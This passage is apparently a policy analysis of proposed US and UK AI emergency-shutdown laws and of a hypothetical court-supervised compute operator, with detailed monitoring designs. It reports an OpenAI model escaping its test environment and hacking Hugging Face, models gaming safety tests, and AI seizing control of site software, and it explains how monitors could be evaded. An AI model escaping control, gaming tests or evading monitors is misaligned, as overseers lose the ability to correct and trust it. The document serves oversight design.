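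This duty would last as long as the company remained very large, whereas a monitor's term is three years. The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, so it could look for a lenient one. To discourage this, Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if models it had checked proved too dangerous. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored, so it would have a strong reason to report problems in writing.

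Verifiers would apply a vague standard. They would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is much harder to settle than whether a factory's dryers are clean. They could also recommend changes but not order them. The developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for withholding access or failing to respond, but the bill leaves Commerce to decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory.

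None of this would apply to a company that only runs data centers, however large, because it has not trained a frontier model. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. States could still make compute operators screen their customers, because a company that neither trains nor owns a model is not a developer under the bill.

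### Emergency orders under section 8

Section 8 would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

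The secretary would begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. If the secretary serves an order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to request a hearing. If it asks on March 11, the secretary must decide by April 10, and the order lapses on April 15 unless a final order has replaced it. If it asks on March 1, the secretary must decide by March 31, and the provisional order ends by April 7.

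A final order would last 90 days. The secretary could renew it repeatedly, but each renewal would require a new finding of imminent risk based on current facts.

Only the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. could review these orders. Unless the developer claimed a violation of the Constitution, it would have to wait until the secretary had issued a final order. Until then, its only hearing would be inside the department that had issued the order. An 18-day suspension like Anthropic's would normally be over before a judge could consider it. When the court did review an order, it would apply the same lenient "arbitrary and capricious" standard as in Abbott's decree.

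Anyone who violated an order binding them could owe up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting separately. A willful violation could carry up to ten years in prison. The attorney general could also seek an injunction, and the judge would have to grant it on proof of an actual or impending violation, without the usual showing of irreparable harm.

The bill covers compute operators only indirectly. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them. A data center operator that kept running a suspended model after learning of the order could therefore face the same penalties as the developer, but the bill gives only the developer a right to a hearing. It does not authorize an order against an operator for its own failings, such as renting machines to customers it never checked, unless the operator is also a frontier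 developer.

### Where a supervised return could fit

Every emergency order would have to state the criteria for ending it and, if the developer could fix the problem, describe the fix. Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic apparently did neither. The secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order, and would have to lift all or part of it once those criteria were met or the danger had passed.

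These clauses could allow a model to return under supervision. The criteria could require a licensed verifier to confirm the fix. An order can also apply only when certain safeguards are missing, so the secretary could let a model back online as long as those safeguards stay in place. For very large developers, Commerce could demand extra assessments after a serious incident.

But the US House bill has no clause on negotiated orders or monitors, and section 8 is badly suited to long supervision. An order requires imminent danger, which a successful fix should remove. The secretary could argue that the danger would return if the developer were free to drop the safeguards, but would have to make that case again every 90 days. PG&E needed years of supervision, and few of its problems would have counted as imminent dangers on any given day.

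A consent decree would work better. The attorney general, and state attorneys general who sign up to receive reports, could seek injunctions against developers that breach the bill's reporting and verification duties. A developer could settle such a suit by accepting a monitor for several years under a judge's supervision. The suit would have to concern one of those duties, so a model's danger alone would not be grounds for it.

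Section 8 might also prevent some decrees. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict or "condition" a developer's use of a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the Justice Department negotiated a decree under another law mainly to control such a risk, someone could argue that the decree was invalid. Congress could solve this by adding a sentence that lets the secretary or the attorney general accept a supervised, court-enforceable agreement instead of a suspension.

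### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft bill

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The secretary of homeland security could order any of these steps after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to report incidents and preserve technical records of them.

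Lieu and Moran cited an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also argued that Commerce had to stretch export law to suspend Anthropic's models. The bill's supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network and ControlAI, which all campaign for AI safety measures. ControlAI called the bill a good step but said it did not go far enough to address superintelligent AI.

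Graduated orders would help with a supervised return, because officials could restore a system in stages. But the sponsors' summary does not describe such a process, and it puts the duties on developers, not compute operators. The two July bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize a shutdown over imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without fixing this, the homeland security secretary might be unable to use much of the new power. The Kill Switch Act had not become law by early December either, and it faces the same January deadline.

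On October 16, 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own draft AI safety bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough."

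The critics are right that the government could act less freely under Anthropic's draft, and evaluators without licenses would have less to lose by being lenient. But starting in court would make supervised operation easier to arrange, because the case would be before a judge from the first day and the two sides could negotiate a consent decree there.

### Britain's proposal for data centers

A proposed British amendment would apply directly to compute operators. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, put forward *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) with 11 supporters, including Conservatives. It would let ministers make regulations giving the government power to shut down a data center, or an AI system running there, in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. It would also require certain steps before the data center could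 reopen.

Operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular drills. After a shutdown, an operator could resume only after reporting on the incident and taking measures to prevent another. The amendment does not require an independent expert to check those measures, and it leaves the details to later regulations.

If an operator broke the rules and officials closed its site themselves, the operator could apply to the High Court. The court could cancel or change the requirements, add new ones or order compensation. Its power to add requirements would presumably allow it to appoint a monitor. The amendment does not give operators the same right to challenge the original shutdown order.

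The House of Commons finished with the wider bill on June 16, and a House of Lords committee examined it in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Members of the Lords also called for an AI kill switch, but Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that British companies also needed to rely less on foreign technology.

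The government rejected the idea on September 11, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, citing the BBC). That objection is weaker in the United States, where most leading developers are based, and when the danger comes from a particular data center, such as one an attacker has taken over.

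In October the government proposed its own clause for the same bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models, and penalize those that refused. The powers could cover a developer if a British data center or energy company relied on its model. Smith objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause, and that extra regulation could delay Britain's access to foreign models.

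## An order for a compute operator, worked through

No real operator appears to be under such an order, so the terms are easiest to test on a hypothetical company, Larkfield Compute. Larkfield owns 100,000 AI chips in one large data center and rents them out through 2,000 customer accounts. Its customers include AI developers, a hospital group, a weather service and several resellers.

Larkfield has a Commerce Department license to serve certain foreign customers, on two conditions. It must report the real user behind every account, and it must notify Commerce before any customer starts a training run of more than 10^26 operations, the size above which the FRONTIER Act would cover a model. An employee then tells Commerce that sales managers recorded false names for some customers to keep their business. Larkfield admits this, but doesn't know how many accounts have false names or what those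 customers were running.

Suppose the government sues over the license, as existing export law would probably allow, and files a consent decree that Larkfield has already signed. The second license condition keeps the decree's terms about training runs within the scope of the lawsuit.

### How much time an overseer would have

Assume that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a leading chip could do in 2023. Assume also that training uses 40% of that capacity, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If one customer controlled the whole site, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 29 days:

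- 100,000 chips × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

ZTE's coordinator at first reported quarterly, as Google's committee does. On that schedule, the customer could start training the day after one report and finish two months before the next. With chips two and a half times as fast, training would take less than 12 days. The customer could then copy the finished model to another country, and no order against Larkfield would get it back.

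A customer with fewer chips needs proportionally longer. With 5,000 chips, the same run takes about 579 days and is only 16% complete after three months. A limit on chips per customer is therefore probably the least burdensome protection available. It gives courts and agencies time to act without anyone having to guess what the customer intends. It does much less against a customer who brings in a model trained elsewhere and uses it for cyberattacks, because the attacks might need only a few hundred chips.

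### What stops and what continues

Four terms take effect on the day the judge signs the order:

- Larkfield cuts off every account it knows to be false, but preserves that customer's files and logs as evidence.
- It accepts no new customers or resellers.
- No customer may use more than 5,000 chips at once, counting every account linked to it. Customers already above the limit have 24 hours to save their work and scale down.
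- Nobody at Larkfield may delete customer records or logs.

Everything else continues, so the hospital group keeps its patient systems and AI developers can still run smaller jobs. Larkfield must recheck the identity behind each of its 100 largest accounts within 14 days and behind the rest within 90 days, then suspend any account whose identity it can't confirm.

These terms are much narrower than the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic, because Larkfield can switch off individual accounts. The Larkfield order also names the company's subsidiaries and bars it from avoiding the chip limit by sending a customer's work to another company's data center.

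### The overseer, the power to halt work, and the payments

The government nominates three candidates for overseer, Larkfield may strike one, and the judge appoints one of the others. Only the judge can remove the overseer. The overseer and staff cannot have worked for Larkfield, its resellers or its largest customers in the two years before they start, and cannot work for them for two years after they leave.

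Google's committee took 115 days to begin substantial work. In that time, a customer using all of Larkfield's chips could complete nearly four runs of 10^26 operations each. The order therefore includes contracts that are ready to sign, and its chip limit takes effect before the overseer arrives.

The overseer can enter the site unannounced, interview any employee without a manager present, and read files about customers, including those that resellers hold. The overseer also gets a live, read-only copy of the logs showing which account is using which chips, but needs the judge's permission to look at a customer's data or models.

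None of the overseers in the earlier cases could halt operations, but a 29-day run leaves little time for letters between lawyers. At Larkfield the power to stop work has three levels:

1. The overseer can freeze one account for up to 72 hours.
2. Commerce can stop any account, or all large training runs. Larkfield must comply within an hour and can object afterward. The order lapses after 14 days unless the judge confirms it.
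3. Only the judge can close the whole site.

A mistaken freeze would do little harm to a developer that saves its training progress regularly, as most do, but it could do far more harm to a hospital. The overseer must therefore give customers whose work protects life or health a chance to respond before a freeze, unless the account itself is causing the danger.

Payments for missed deadlines have to be large enough to affect Larkfield's decisions. If it earns $2 an hour from each chip, it takes in $4.8 million a day. Abbott's rate of $30,000 a day would be about 0.6% of that. Larkfield instead owes 10% of its daily revenue, or $480,000, for each day a report or a customer check is late, and twice that for each day after the 30th. A delay of 100 days would cost $81.6 million. The money comes out of an escrow account, as at ZTE.

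### Finding the false customers

The overseer first needs to know how widespread the false names are. If checking one customer's file properly takes six hours, ten reviewers working 40 hours a week would need 30 weeks to check all 2,000 accounts. They could check a random sample of 300 in four and a half weeks.

Suppose 20 accounts are false and each has a 15% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all 20 is about 0.85^20, or 4%, so it has about a 96% chance of including at least one. On average it would include three.

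A random sample is much worse at finding a few bad accounts. With five false accounts, the chance of including at least one falls to 56%, and with a single false account it is only 15%. Drawing a fresh sample each quarter would raise the chance of including at least one of the five to 96% over a year.

These figures also depend on reviewers recognizing every false file they read. If they recognize only half, the chance of catching at least one of the original 20 drops from 96% to about 79%. They may recognize fewer than half when the files come from a careful front company like the one that held Babak Zanjani's main account at Binance.

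The overseer should therefore also check every account that uses many chips and search all 2,000 accounts for shared devices, payment details and staff logins. Without that search, a customer could get around the 5,000-chip limit by opening 20 accounts. The list of accounts should come from billing records and chip logs, not from the customer database that the managers falsified. After the first sample, the reviewers work through the remaining accounts in order of size.

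### Checking what the machines are doing

A data center's scheduling software records which account used which chips and for how long. The overseer can use those job logs to add up each customer's operations every day without seeing any of its data. The order sets an alarm at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the license threshold. A customer using the whole site would trigger it in about three days, which would leave the overseer 26 days to respond before the customer reached the threshold.

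In the 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that this kind of monitoring can respect customers' privacy. Cloud companies already hold most of the information they need to estimate how much computing a job has used. The same information can help them tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

Larkfield could falsify its logs, so the overseer needs evidence from outside the company. The chipmaker's invoices show how many chips Larkfield bought, and inspectors can compare those invoices with the serial numbers in racks they pick at random. If Larkfield bought 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for only 92,000, it has to explain where the other 8,000 went.

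Power use provides another check. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts when busy, so the full site draws 140 megawatts. If the logs show 60,000 busy chips while the utility's meter reads close to 140 megawatts, about 40,000 chips are probably doing unrecorded work. The meter won't reveal a small hidden job, because an extra 1,000 busy chips would add about 1%, and a hot day could add as much by making the cooling work harder. Any generators on the site need meters too.

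Files, logs, chip counts and power readings can show who used the chips and how much, but they can't show exactly what a customer trained. In 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check that:

1. The chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings used at each step.
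3. An inspector reruns a short part of the training from that record and checks that the result matches the fingerprint.

To lie about its training, a developer would have to make a false record that still produced the right fingerprints, which should be very hard. But the method only works if the chips record fingerprints securely and the customer cooperates.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues warned that much of the technology did not exist yet or had not been through serious attempts to defeat it. Larkfield's order could fund a trial of these methods, but making public safety depend on them would be a mistake.

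### Records and customers' secrets

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI (which the administration now calls "Super Intelligence"). According to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what instructions people gave, what they decided and what the system did. One sample question is whether independent staff could reconstruct an AI agent's actions across several systems and outside companies.

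The memo creates no new legal duties and does not require a particular way of keeping records. It also says that a good program can fail. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may give credit for a program that focused on the right risks, and that early detection can be strong evidence that the program worked. But prosecutors should also question whether a company was reasonable to choose "zero data retention", under which an AI provider does not store customers' requests or the model's answers.

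A company like Larkfield would therefore have some reason to keep better records, but the guidance lets it decide which ones, so the order has to be specific. Larkfield must keep records for five years of each customer's identity, the size and timing of the customer's jobs, and the chips they ran on. If Larkfield uses AI agents to approve customers or assign chips, it must also keep the agents' instructions and a log of what they did.

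Many customers would dislike this. Nvidia, Palantir, Booz Allen Hamilton and Novo Nordisk have restricted their use of Anthropic's most advanced models because Anthropic keeps usage logs for 30 days, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic’s Fable Over Data Retention* (2026). But 30 days would be too short for Larkfield's overseer, because every record of a 29-day run would be gone a month after the run ended.

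The order covers job records but not customers' data, which answers most of the objection. Job records can still be sensitive, since a rival would benefit from knowing that a developer had just doubled its chips. The overseer's staff therefore work on Larkfield's premises and cannot take copies away. Hackers can also target overseers. The AI evaluator METR had two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

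### What evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI may see

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Both had signed the White House Accord, a September 2026 pledge that PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) criticizes for leaving the companies to police themselves.

Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом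 на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms were tested in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the categories announced three weeks earlier.

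An earlier review had stricter terms that let Anthropic veto it entirely, but Anthropic made no redactions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. That review relied only on a report Anthropic had written, so it probably contained less that Anthropic wanted to hide. A reviewer with deeper access can reach a better-informed conclusion but may be able to show readers less of the evidence for it.

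On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

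Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the six cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. They can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab's staff can see a handful of models, the models' raw reasoning and many records of past training runs and tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will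 receive the full, unredacted findings.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. These evaluators can still see things that outsiders usually can't, and readers can judge their reports more easily because the evaluators are allowed to explain the limits of their access.

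Companies can withdraw voluntary access or never grant it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Larkfield would risk contempt of court if it refused its overseer access. The order should also drop the rule on employee interviews, because a company that has hidden its customers should not decide whether the overseer can report what a worker said. The overseer publishes a report every six months, says what kind of material it leaves out, and asks the judge to settle disputes over redactions.

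### Tests for lifting the limits

The tests for ending supervision should be ones the overseer can carry out. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on safety tests only because its training taught it to game them. She thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature given the state of the science. Larkfield's overseer can avoid much of this problem because the breach concerned customers' identities, which are easier to check than a model's intentions.

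Larkfield can ask the judge to lift the limits once it meets four conditions:

- The overseer has checked all 2,000 accounts, and two later random samples of 300, taken three months apart, contain no false ones.
- Testers posing as customers have tried to open 20 accounts with false details, and Larkfield's staff have stopped at least 18.
- Job logs, chip counts and power readings have matched closely for six months.
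- Larkfield has stopped a test job within five minutes on four unannounced occasions.

One clean sample of 300 would not prove much, because as many as 18 false accounts could still exist at the usual 95% confidence level. Two clean samples reduce that maximum to nine. The chip limit first rises to 20,000. At that limit, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 145 days. The limit ends six months after that increase if nothing has gone wrong.

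The overseer certifies the test results, and the judge decides whether to end the order. Unlike PG&E's probation, the order has no fixed end date. To keep the order fair to Larkfield, the tests do not change after the judge signs it, and Larkfield can ask for a hearing if the overseer withholds certification for more than 60 days.

Much of a monitor's effect seems to fade after the monitor leaves, so some checks have to continue. Inspectors check 100 random accounts every six months for five years. Each sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one of 20 false accounts, and four samples over two years would have a 98% chance. The alarm at 10^25 operations costs little to run, so Commerce should make it a permanent condition of the license.

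### Scarce experts, essential services and slow judges

Few people understand both AI training and data-center hardware, and the leading AI companies pay them well. Several companies already want the same evaluators, and METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Money is less of a problem than it was, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Most of the work at Larkfield doesn't need rare skills. Accountants can trace a customer's owners and electrical engineers can read meters, so the overseer may need only two or three AI specialists. Finding those specialists would be harder if courts put ten operators under orders in the same year.

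An operator can be too hard to punish when its customers provide essential services. If Larkfield hosts a hospital's systems, its lawyers will argue at every hearing that closing it would endanger patients. The FDA faced a similar problem when families depended on Abbott's formula. The order therefore requires Larkfield to arrange backup computing elsewhere for customers whose work protects life or health, and to practice moving them within 30 days. The threat of closure is more believable if those customers can move.

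Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but they rarely understand job logs and may be busy with other trials, so it is best to settle as much as possible in advance. At Larkfield, passing 10^25 operations without approval freezes the account automatically, and the judge reviews the freeze later. This is similar to how a positive test for bacteria stops production at Abbott's plant. A court-appointed technical adviser could help with disputes that the order does not cover.

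### Supervised operation or a closed site

The first reason to supervise Larkfield rather than close it is that most of its customers did nothing wrong. Closure could also make the public less safe, because Larkfield's hidden customers would take their work to another operator, perhaps one that nobody was watching. Under supervision, investigators keep receiving logs and may learn who those customers are. Other operators with false accounts would also be more willing to report themselves if they expected supervision rather than closure.

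The strongest reason to stay shut is that some harm is permanent. Nobody can recall a copied model the way Abbott could recall suspect formula. PG&E's equipment kept starting deadly fires while a judge and a monitor supervised the company. The overseer would also depend partly on records from a company that has already falsified some.

Checks can come too late even when everyone is honest. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. A model can also do serious damage while a company uses it internally before release.

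People who want the site closed "until safety is shown" need to say what would show it. If Cotra is right about the science, nobody can yet prove that a very powerful model is safe, so the closure might never end. Some would accept an indefinite ban on training the most powerful models, but it would be much harder to defend shutting down hospital records systems or weather forecasting in the same building.

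Supervised operation is the better choice for Larkfield because it can stop large training runs while the rest of the site keeps working, and the overseer can check the main facts without trusting the company. The whole site should close instead if Larkfield's logs did not match its power use, if it lied again under the order, or if an intruder or an AI system had taken control of the software that runs the site. Switching off selected accounts would offer little protection in those cases, because nobody could be sure that the switches worked. Larkfield should have to prove that independent engineers had rebuilt its controls before it turned any chips back on.

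The choice is also harder when a frontier developer owns the data center, because there is no separate customer whose records could contradict the operator's. A 5,000-chip limit would stop most of what the developer built the site to do. The developer could still run its existing models for customers, but an overseer would have to watch the training itself, with at least the access METR has at Anthropic, backed by a court order.
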